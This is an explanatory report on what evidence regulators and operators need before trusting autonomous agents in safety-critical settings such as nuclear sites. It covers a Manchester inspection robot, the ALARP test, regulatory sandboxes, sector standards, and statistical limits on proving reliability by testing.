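# What evidence safety-critical users need before they trust autonomous agents

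## Who has to be convinced, and of what?

Safety assurance for autonomous agents means finding out, and showing others, whether an agent is safe enough to use where a failure could injure people or cause serious damage. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Driverless vehicles, robots that inspect nuclear stores, and some programs that plan work in power stations can be agents. Safety-critical users are the people and organisations that operate, approve or rely on such systems in dangerous settings, including nuclear site operators, railways, airlines, hospitals, grid companies and their regulators.

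Developers usually give these users test results, such as the share of tasks the agent completed or how well it avoided obstacles in a simulator, and sometimes a mathematical proof that covers part of the software. A plant operator can accept all of this as true and still be unable to approve the agent. The operator has to decide whether the agent will keep the risk to people low enough while doing a particular job in a particular building, and what will happen when something goes wrong, and test scores are rarely enough to settle either question.

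### An inspection robot that passed its tests

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a September 2024 workshop, describes a small robot at the University of Manchester that regularly inspects a room containing radioactive material and takes photographs for later analysis. The robot, a four-wheeled commercial model called the AgileX Scout Mini, has two subsystems. A conventional control system works out the robot's position, plans a route and drives the wheels. A separate safety agent checks for breaches of a safety limit and intervenes when it detects one. This agent is an example of a safety monitor, a simpler component that can stop or override the system it monitors.

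In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a prototype whose safety agent had one rule: the robot must stop if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They checked the result in two ways that engineers carefully distinguish.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Benjumea and colleagues ran the safety agent through a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program. It confirmed that whenever the agent registers an obstacle as too close, the agent later registers that the robot has stopped. Validation checks that the specified system does what its users need in its real setting. To test this, the team sent the robot round a laboratory course of cones and barrels, shifted some of them away from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle that was too close.

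These results are good, but they do not justify letting the robot into a nuclear store. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a stopped robot is not necessarily in a safe state, particularly if it has stopped near something hazardous, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. A site manager would probably see at once that if the robot halts beside a strong radiation source and will not restart, someone may have to go in and fetch it, when the robot was meant to keep people out. The specification was met, but it may have been wrong, or at least incomplete.

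Engineers would describe the trouble in terms of hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. A robot rolling towards a waste container from 3 cm away is in a hazardous state even if it never touches the container. The 5 cm rule deals with that hazard but not with the stranded robot, which is also a hazard.

The results also depend on the robot's operating domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for and the site has approved it to work in. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues list three assumptions behind the mission: the robot receives a detailed map of the inspection points, the charging station is outside the room, and radiation levels stay stable once the robot is inside. A leak that raised the dose rate would take the robot out of its operating domain, and the laboratory runs would then be poor evidence of how it would behave. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal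 Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a version of the robot that does not assume stable radiation. It patrols four points in a fixed order, keeps out of no-go zones such as known hot spots, slows down when the dose rate passes one threshold and halts for retrieval when it passes a higher one. A low battery ends the mission early. Handling these extra conditions adds behaviour that someone has to justify.

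Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work that produces that confidence. For the inspection robot, it would have to combine the proof, the laboratory runs, evidence about the sensors and an account of what happens after the robot stops. Assurance is usually presented as an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which is called a safety case when the property is safety. The assurance work for this robot is unfinished, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

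### Three kinds of agent

The Manchester safety agent belongs to a family of agents that run on explicit rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use the term "rational agent" for software that programmers structure in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief here is only a stored statement. When the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, returns a reading below 5 cm, the software stores the belief "too close", and a rule links that belief to stopping. An engineer can read the rule and see why the robot stopped. A program with one rule doesn't need this vocabulary (Fisher and colleagues make the same remark about thermostats), but the vocabulary becomes useful when an agent has to weigh several goals against each other.

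Learned controllers get some or all of their behaviour from training data. They are common in vehicles and in robots that have to interpret images or other messy signals. One of Farrell and colleagues' eleven case studies is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar. The networks learned what a pipe looks like on sonar from examples rather than from an engineer's description. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rule-based systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems typically cope better with scale.

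Language-model agents are the newest of the three. A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. It becomes an agent when software around it lets its output trigger tools that, for example, query a database, run a calculation, send an email or issue a work order. The model receives an instruction, requests a tool, receives the result as text, and continues until it reports that the task is finished. The same model can draft letters and reschedule maintenance crews, so its developer may have no particular plant in mind when testing it. None of the eleven case studies uses a language model to choose the actions.

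One machine can contain more than one kind of agent. A rule-based safety agent may supervise a learned controller, and evidence about the safety agent then applies to the controller only as far as the supervision works. The word "AI" adds to the confusion. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), defines AI as technology that learns from data or experience, so an agent that runs purely on hand-written rules falls outside the definition even though it acts on its own.

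### Who decides, and who answers for it

The duty holder is the organisation legally answerable for the safety of an operation. On a British nuclear site, that is the site licensee. It decides whether to use the agent, under what restrictions, and when to withdraw it. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, guidance for the British nuclear industry on the government's website, places responsibility for managing risk with the duty holder, and buying an agent from a supplier does not transfer that responsibility. This is the main reason a developer's assurance that a product is safe carries limited weight. If the robot damages a container, the licensee has to explain why it thought the robot acceptable, and the vendor's tests alone would be a weak justification.

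A regulator judges whether the duty holder has made its case, and can refuse permission or stop the work. It answers to the public for that judgement and does not run the plant. The Manchester workshop brought together six British regulatory and assurance bodies with varied remits: the Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Environment Agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Approval from one regulator does not bind another. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that if one of them accepts an AI system in a given situation, the other two may still want their own assessment. Certification, where a sector uses it, is a formal finding by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one,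 so a developer's research result is not a substitute for it.

The independent assessor is a person or body outside the development team who judges whether the safety evidence is sufficient. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, explain that for safety functions on British nuclear sites, the case to the regulator has two "legs". For the first, the developer shows that it controlled the design and checking of the system well. For the second, someone independent checks the testing programme and the final software, on the hardware that will run it. A developer's own tests of its agent, however honest, count only towards the first leg. The assessor is responsible for the quality of the check, but the duty holder decides whether to operate.

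Front-line operators make the smallest and most frequent decisions: whether to believe the agent this time and whether to take over. They largely trust their present equipment. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and readily notice when one malfunctions. Many learned systems give users little information about how they produced an output, and the regulators expect two opposite failures: some operators will second-guess the agent whatever it does, while others will come to trust it so completely that they stop checking and are no longer an effective backup. Operators therefore need to know what the agent can and cannot do, how to recognise a fault, and how to get control back.

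An insurer's interest is financial. It decides whether to cover the operation, at what price and with which exclusions, and pays when a covered loss occurs. A policy may show that someone has priced the risk, but it cannot replace the duty holder's own demonstration of safety.

### The legal test of "low enough"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British duty holders to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry calls this test ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which concerned a road in a coal mine. Timber supported only half the length of one section, and the cost of making the rest safe was not great compared with the risk to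 life. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it.

The test deliberately favours safety. HSE explains that a duty holder must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so showing that the cost is somewhat higher than the benefit is no defence. ONR also disregards a duty holder's ability to pay. A reasonably foreseeable harm counts even if it has never happened. In practice, few decisions start from a calculation. Anderson and Dennis describe how the duty holder first applies established good practice and standards, and turns to cost-benefit analysis only where these do not fit. Some risks are so high that they are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.

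In the prototype inspection robot, for example, the control system and the safety agent run on the same hardware and take their distance readings from the same LiDAR. Benjumea and colleagues accepted this shortcut for a proof of concept but would want to remove it in a final deployment. If the LiDAR fails, navigation and protection both fail. Under ALARP, the site operator would have to fit a second sensor and a separate computer unless it could show that the expense was grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. It would also have to explain why it chose an autonomous robot over possible alternatives, such as a remote-controlled vehicle or a fixed camera.

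A test measures only how one design performed. Even a 100% pass rate therefore cannot show that the duty holder has met ALARP, which depends on what else they could have done to reduce the risk.

### Safe in a stated use and place

Regulators assess an autonomous agent for a particular use, just as they license a particular nuclear plant on a particular site, with limits on how its operator may run it. Anderson and Dennis write that hazard analysis has to consider the robot within its task and environment, and that studies of a robot's behaviour that leave out the specific task and location are not sufficient on their own for a safety case. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a vision system that has learned to detect fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. If the same software is moved to a room full of safety-related equipment, the case for using it changes, because the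 lighting, the camera angles, the likely kinds of fire and the consequences of missing one may all differ.

Another example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC shows that harm can occur far from the agent. A power station uses an AI system to analyse maintenance data for its turbine, which steam drives to generate electricity, and to determine which maintenance items can be reduced. The system's apparent purpose is economic, but less maintenance may lead to more spurious trips, which are unnecessary automatic shutdowns of the turbine. A turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, and every reactor trip is a demand on the reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down when conditions pass a set limit. Nuclear engineers try to avoid unnecessary demands on this system.

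Some invented figures show why. Suppose the protection system fails to act once in every 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, it will fail on average once in 10,000 years. If the agent skips maintenance and demands rise to three a year, the system will fail three times as often, even though the agent never touched it and it is as reliable on each demand as before.

The regulators do not specify what sort of AI does the analysis. A language-model agent with access to the maintenance records could plausibly do it, and a station might also let the agent itself remove items from the schedule. That would leave engineers less time to catch a bad decision before it took effect. The agent's developer might test it on thousands of old records and find that it predicts worn bearings better than the station's staff do, but the score would not include reactor trips. To include them, the developer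 would need to know how this turbine trips, how often a turbine trip causes a reactor trip, and how many demands the station's safety analysis allows for in a year. The duty holder has most of that knowledge.

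## What evidence do regulators and operators ask for?

Several regulators have described, before any formal application, what evidence they would want from anyone proposing to use an autonomous agent. Most of this material is British, much of it comes from the nuclear industry, and it deals with robots and image classifiers far more than with language-model agents. It also covers regulators' views better than operators'. Nuclear operators took part in one of the exercises and supplied its examples, but regulators, consultants, university researchers and an engineer from industry wrote the reports. None of the reports describes a survey of the plant staff who would work beside an agent.

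### Six British bodies on inspection robots

The Manchester workshop of 2 September 2024 covered the widest range of sectors. Its host was CRADLE, a robotics research centre that the University of Manchester runs with the engineering company Amentum. Speakers from the six bodies discussed what makes an autonomous inspection robot hard to assure and what evidence they would expect in its assurance case. The participants, who also included people from industry and universities, then split into groups to discuss whether the case should differ from one for a machine with a human operator. The groups worked on four examples: a ground vehicle that looks for landslips beside a railway, the nuclear inspection robot, a pair of underwater robots that check the supports of a pier, and a drone that finds and puts out fires.

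Abeywickrama and colleagues pooled the answers by theme to keep the six bodies anonymous. As a result, a reader cannot tell whether the aviation regulator and the rail body wanted the same thing, or whether five of the six named an item or only one did. The evidence they expected included:

- a systematic hazard analysis and a security analysis, both from the early stages of design
- an account of every mode of operation, including the fallback modes that the robot enters after a failure
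- the assumptions behind the case, both about what the robot can do and about its surroundings
- the alternative designs that the team considered, in keeping with ALARP
- a mixture of simulated and physical tests, with trials in a restricted area before wider use
- tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other
- proof that human operators can intervene, and measures against foreseeable misuse
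- evidence about maintenance, recovery from malfunctions and reliability in harsh conditions

The participants also wanted compliance with existing standards where possible, and good records of how the developer built the system and handled its data.

As built, the Manchester prototype would most clearly fail on independence, because its navigation and its safety agent share a computer and a LiDAR, and more laboratory runs would not fix that. Several other items also concern decisions that a team makes early. A developer can run more trials on a finished robot, but it cannot easily separate two subsystems or show that it seriously considered other designs at the time. This is probably why the participants asked for a safety case that starts during early design.

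The groups' concerns about autonomy varied with the robot. The rail group wanted the safety case to show that the ground vehicle would not stray into operational areas, and observed that human-operated systems often cope better with trespassers. The nuclear group suggested limiting the safety claims to the parts of the system that are autonomous and using proven technology for the rest. It also noted that if the robot's mapping software goes wrong, the robot may miss an inspection without hitting anything, so the failure might go unnoticed. For the underwater robots, participants wanted evidence that performance would not degrade over long, repetitive work. The drone group thought autonomy would reduce human error but worried about the machine's decisions in uncertain conditions.

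These answers partly conflict with the evidence list. The list includes proof that an operator can intervene, while the groups wanted safety mechanisms that allow for the absence of human oversight. A robot may need both, for example if its radio link drops and later returns. Relying on the operator requires evidence that the operator would notice the problem in time. When that isn't possible, the safety case needs another basis, such as the redundant hardware that some participants proposed. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not say when one would do instead of the other.

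### Consequence, autonomy and the case for simplicity

Four officials from the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote the regulators' joint 2024 paper, with help from colleagues but no outside participants. The regulators state that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance, so an applicant could follow all of it and still face further demands.

The paper sorts uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself. If the AI only informs people and its failure would have little effect on safety, the regulators may allow more flexibility. If the AI acts with little supervision but a failure would have small consequences, staff have less time to respond to a fault, and the operator has to maintain the AI to keep its performance from degrading.

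The regulators demand more evidence when a failure could seriously affect safety. When an AI helps engineers design or maintain a safety system, someone still has time to check its output, and the regulators want that check to be robust because an error could otherwise stay hidden. They also warn that using the same AI at several reactors could introduce the same fault at all of them. When an AI runs control or protection functions, there may be no time to check its output, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

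An agent falls on the more autonomous side of this scheme almost by definition, but the time available to review its work varies. An engineer can spend a day reviewing an agent's draft of next month's inspection schedule for a safety-related pump before anyone acts on it. But if the same agent adjusts the pump's flow from second to second, nobody can approve each action, so the evidence has to cover the agent itself or whatever protects the plant from it.

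The regulators do not claim that the scheme measures risk. The scheme can also mislead if the operator judges the consequences too narrowly, which could easily happen in the regulators' turbine-maintenance example. An operator therefore needs a hazard analysis before it can confidently place an agent in the scheme.

Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as the application allows, because engineers can then analyse how it fails. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC conclude that, in many applications, an effective way to manage AI failures may be to put the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They add that AI will sometimes be the wrong choice. Developers should therefore expect to be asked why the job needs a learned system, a question no benchmark addresses.

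The regulators discuss AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. The risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. If so, evidence about the existing risk to workers would support using the AI as much as evidence about the AI itself.

For an application that no standard covers, the regulators expect a gap analysis. Their example is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. The plant operator would gather the standards that apply to parts of the problem, such as control-room design, safety software and the classification of safety functions. It would then identify which provisions cannot apply to the AI and decide how to manage the resulting risk. A provision might require engineers to trace each piece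 of software back to a written requirement, for example. This may be impossible for a neural network, because it gets its behaviour from training data. The plant operator would then have to find other grounds for confidence or install conventional protection.

The paper also goes further than the Manchester list on human intervention. An emergency stop button covers only part of what the regulators want designers to consider: how the AI or the person recognises that intervention is needed, how control passes to the person, and when and how the AI gets it back.

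### What happened when regulators tried it on real proposals

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together without making a formal decision about it. ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a sandbox on nuclear AI in 2023, when the safety consultancy Adelard produced parts of a mock safety, security and environment case for ONR and its partners. The regulators' concluding report, quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, found "limited established relevant good practice" against which to regulate AI. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs similar international exercises called RegLab. ONR and the Environment Agency sit on the programme's management board, which supports three international sandboxes on nuclear uses of AI.

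ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a larger British attempt, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. The regulators involved were ONR, the Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point C brought the proposals. The testing company TÜV SÜD and the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also contributed. More than 20 people took part, according to ONR's announcement of the results (2026). They met in short online workshops and then in one-day in-person sessions, where they drafted fragments of a mock assurance case with three main claims: that the developer has defined the requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will go on meeting them.

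Both uses relied on models that learn one task from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so neither was an agent in the full sense. They are still informative because the discussions covered how each model would fit into real work.

One use was the inspection of welds by radiography, which produces X-ray-like images of the metal. One AI component would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would decide which defects needed action. A qualified radiographer would look at every image with an actionable defect but only at a sample of the cleared ones. ONR points out that the developer has to balance false alarms, which cause extra work, against missed defects, which create a safety risk. Most missed defects would be in the cleared images, which people check least, so the operator would need strong evidence about those images in particular. The developers had also trained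 and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm over a sound weld.

The other use was handling nuclear waste. In one version, a model picks out certain items by sight to keep more heavily contaminated waste out of the low-level waste, and a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks how radioactive those items are. The model currently detects about 80% of what it should. The present manual process, which combines human inspection with gamma checks, makes no such errors, and the operator wants to work faster without introducing any. On this description, the gamma detector checks the items that the model has picked out, so the operator would need separate evidence about the items that the model misses.

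According to ONR's technical findings, an organisation that buys AI has to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that its own staff can judge what a supplier is offering and understand how the product may fail. ONR found a shortage of these skills in the nuclear sector. A supplier may also refuse to share training data or detailed performance figures on intellectual property grounds, and may later issue an update that invalidates the earlier evidence. The duty holder therefore needs to agree contractual access to evidence before it buys.

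The findings on the AI itself are cautious. ONR writes that if the requirements are incomplete, the risk assessment lacks a reference point, and it becomes hard even to say what counts as a failure. Suitable data may also be scarce, even for a competent developer. Manufacturers of nuclear components make few bad welds, so there are few examples to learn from. A developer can add synthetic images or borrow data from other applications, but then has to consider whether they are appropriate. A duty holder that moves the system to a new use has to reassess the assurance case, although general lessons may carry over and save time.

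ONR also asks whether years of reliance on the AI will weaken people's skills. The safety case needs to consider this where staff keep responsibility for the final decision or have to step in when the AI is unavailable. The developer's tests before delivery could not provide this evidence.

New systems have no operating history, so one suggestion is that the operator could start with strict controls, record false positives and false negatives during early operation, and relax some controls once the record shows they are unnecessary. This seems sensible where a mistake is recoverable, as in a sorting line with a second check. It is much less attractive where the first serious error could hurt someone, and ONR makes it a condition that the system can "fail safely".

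The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This falls short of approval, because ONR had limited information, the industrial partners had little time to comment on the report, and a separate team will assess any real application. ONR also says that the narrow, single-task models made the problem easier. A person can more easily check whether a model has found a real defect in a radiograph than check the outputs of a general-purpose generative model. The sandbox therefore provides little support for putting a language-model agent in charge of plant equipment.

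### The research that ONR commissioned

ONR has also paid Adelard for desk research. A 2021 study for ONR found that the regulator's safety principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) and *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) followed in March 2026. Both draw on published work and earlier projects, and Adelard recommends surveying licensees and suppliers to find out which uses they want.

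The *Characterisation* concludes that, with present methods, nobody can show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. Much of the difficulty starts with the specification. Engineers normally write down what a program should do for every input and then show that it does so. AI tends to be useful where they cannot write this down. Adelard remarks that with such a specification, they could probably build the function without AI.

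AI undermines both legs of a British nuclear safety case. The first leg depends on the developer following good practice to prevent faults or to find and remove them. Good practice for AI is unsettled, and engineers cannot trace a bad output to a particular design decision as they would in ordinary software. The second leg is independent assessment, but assessors can do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and examine the outputs.

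Adelard asks the duty holder to justify the whole system, including the people who use the AI, the equipment around it and the data behind it, but does not conclude that nuclear sites should avoid AI. The duty holder has to show that the system tolerates the AI's failures, or detects them and recovers, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This fits the regulators' preference for surrounding AI with simpler technology.

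Training and test data are also evidence, and Adelard wants a case for their integrity, sufficiency, and relevance to the intended use. These properties can conflict. Data that match normal operation contain few examples of leaks or sensor failures, which are the events an operator cares about. A developer can include more leaks, but the data then no longer reflect how often leaks occur. Adelard considers this acceptable where a missed event would be dangerous, and expects the developer to document and justify its selection of data.

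The *Route Map* also considers whether anyone would notice a failure, which the three regulators' scheme does not. Adelard distinguishes failures that a conventional monitor or a person would readily spot from outputs that are plausible but wrong. For a function with a minor effect on safety, it rates the risk as low if failures are detectable and medium if they are not. For a safety-critical function, the ratings are medium and high. Autonomy also raises the risk, but Adelard cautions that a purely advisory system can be dangerous if it misleads operators at a critical moment. This caution is relevant to language models, whose mistakes are often fluently worded. The *Route Map* recommends starting with systems that have at most limited control and leaving fully autonomous ones until later.

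ONR interprets this research slightly more hopefully. It accepts that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences, but it now sees signs that a suitable system design may make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some applications. This is compatible with Adelard's position because ONR is discussing whole systems, while Adelard's most pessimistic statements concern the AI component.

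The Manchester participants put considerable weight on explainability, the ability to show why a system produced a given output. This helps an operator question a decision or investigate a fault, but a clear explanation of one decision does not show how often the system will be wrong, and it may come after the damage is done. Adelard raises a related question about whether the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer explains the decision at all, or merely provides a record.

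### What the standards demand

The Manchester participants wanted developers to comply with existing standards, and the three nuclear regulators treat those standards as the starting point for a gap analysis. Many of the standards derive from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. These include IEC 61511 for the process industry, which covers chemical plants and refineries, and ISO 26262 for cars. Aviation has separate standards, DO-178C for airborne software and ARP4754B for the development of aircraft and their systems. Railways use EN 50129 for signalling electronics. Medical device makers use ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software.

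Two newer documents address AI and autonomy directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products, including vehicles without a human driver. The years in the table show which editions it describes.

| Sector | Standard | Main evidence | Explicit assurance case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process industry | IEC 61511 (2016, amended 2017) | Hazard and risk assessment; a target for each safety function; validation; functional safety assessment | No |
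| Aviation | DO-178C (2011); ARP4754B (2023) | Safety assessment that sets the level of rigour; links from requirements to code and tests; test coverage | No |
| Rail signalling | EN 50129 (2018) | Reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety; independent assessment | Yes |
| Road vehicles, electronic faults | ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazard analysis; safety goals; verification and validation | Yes |
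| Road vehicles, AI | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for the AI; evidence about data; testing; monitoring in use | Yes, as an assurance argument for the AI |
| Autonomous products | UL 4600 (2023) | Hazards, operating domain, failures, maintenance and feedback from use | Yes |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 (2019); IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Risk analysis and controls; remaining risk; software life-cycle records; information from use | No |

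A standard with a "no" in the last column can still require as much work as the others. DO-178C, for example, is extremely demanding for the most critical software. Under DO-178C, a developer shows that it has met a list of objectives, and relies on the committee's judgement that software which meets them is good enough. Under EN 50129, the developer itself has to argue that its system is safe, in a safety case.

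Learned behaviour is a bigger problem for the first approach than for the second. The committee based its judgement on experience with software that engineers write from detailed requirements, and that judgement may not hold for a network that learns from examples. An assurance case at least lets the developer explain how the agent differs and offer other evidence, although requiring one doesn't guarantee a good argument.

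In the *Route Map*, Adelard judges AI-specific standards too immature to provide a solid foundation for assessing systems that contain AI. In 2024, the three nuclear regulators thought that agreed AI standards for their industry were unlikely in the near future. An operator who asks only for a certificate of compliance may therefore get one that doesn't cover the AI, the hardest part of the system to assess.

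### Where the lists agree, and what they leave out

All of these bodies want an analysis of what could go wrong in the particular use, and most want to know what happens when the AI fails. The nuclear documents and the Manchester list both call for protection that does not depend on the AI, and for a serious account of the human role. The nuclear regulators and ONR's consultants also largely agree that the AI's own performance will seldom be the main reason to accept a high-consequence system.

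The sources differ on how far to rely on people. The Manchester list includes the ability to intervene as something a developer can prove, while Adelard doubts that a supervisor will recognise plausible errors. British bodies ask developers to compare their system with alternatives because of ALARP, but DO-178C does not require this comparison. The Manchester participants and the nuclear regulators all value standards, but the regulators say current ones do not give enough assurance for high-consequence AI.

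None of these requests specifies how much evidence is enough. The Manchester list includes tests under "varied operational conditions" but doesn't suggest how many conditions, how many runs or what failure rate would be acceptable. Participants said that the evidence should be proportionate to the complexity of the robot's function, and ONR wants it proportionate to the system's role and risk. Both principles are reasonable, but a developer can't use either to decide when to stop testing. Adelard similarly complains that the many published principles for trustworthy AI come with little discussion of how to apply them. It wants researchers to break the principles down into claims and identify the evidence for each, and thinks the nuclear industry is still in the early stages of this work.

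One defence of the vagueness is that British law sets the goal and leaves the method to the duty holder. The right amount of evidence also depends on what else protects people. A fixed number of test runs would be too many for a robot behind a locked door and too few for one that works among staff. But regulators could publish worked examples for a stated robot in a stated room. The sandbox came close to this, although its published summary gives the main claims of the mock assurance case but not how much evidence would have been enough.

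Numerical targets exist where an older practice supplies them. The weld-inspection developers aimed for a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at a 95% confidence level, because that is already the industry's standard for the task. IEC 61511 likewise has ways of setting targets for safety functions in a chemical plant. But the three nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. A plant operator may therefore know how reliable a function has to be and still have no accepted way to tell whether a supplier's 500 successful trials show that it is reliable enough.

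## Why are test results not enough?

An agent that completes 500 trials without a failure probably fails rarely, but a safety-critical user needs to know how rarely. A short formula can answer that if the trials meet certain conditions, but trials of autonomous agents tend not to meet them. Even when they do, confirming a very low failure rate often takes far more trials than anyone can run.

### From a reliability target to a number of trials

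IEC 61508, the general standard behind many of the sector standards, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a task that equipment performs to keep people safe, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. For functions that act only on demand, the standard limits the average probability of failure per demand. According to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), this probability must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. For functions that work continuously, such as steering a vehicle, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

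Let p be the probability that an agent fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. An agent that fails at rate p or higher would pass a test of this length at most 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. For 99% confidence, the length is about 4.6/p.

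Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, worked out how much failure-free experience each level requires. Their figures for 95% confidence are:

| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Clean demands | Failures per hour must be below | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
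| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The supplier's 500 clean trials would therefore support a failure rate below about 0.6%. That is low enough for an on-demand function at SIL 2 but far too high for SIL 3.

Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how many tasks the agent does. After 300 clean runs, the operator knows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. At a 1% rate, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail ten times a day. To show that it fails no more than once every ten days, or once in 10,000 tasks, the operator needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the agent fails once during the test, the operator needs about 47,000 runs.

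Hourly targets are much harder to verify by testing. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One, an architect of driver-assistance software, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. A single car would have to run for about 34,000 years without a failure to support that figure. The enormous mileages quoted for driverless cars come from the same arithmetic. The architect said his field does not yet have the tools or methods to build an assurance case.

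Civil aviation asks for less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one aircraft. The target is not absurd, because meeting it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

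IEC 61508 does not require anyone to demonstrate these numbers for software. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but recommends development methods for its software. They think developers should routinely demonstrate the software's reliability, and knew of very few who had. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, although it notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

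### The results of 1993

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

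Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so the two NASA researchers also asked whether debugging would reach the target faster. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to below 0.1% after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that testers hardly ever trigger. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours on the earlier version may not count as evidence for the repaired one.

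Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, and one with an input a month would need only 16 days. This could help with agents that plan work, because a plant might give such an agent only one job a day. But an agent can take much longer than a tenth of a second to do a job. At ten minutes per job, testing the agent would take about 7,900 years, or eight years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Someone would also have to judge the result of each job.

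Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer who starts with no other knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. To get an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester has to observe a billion first. They also found that other kinds of evidence help less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the corresponding calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next one, which does not justify believing in a failure rate of one in a billion.

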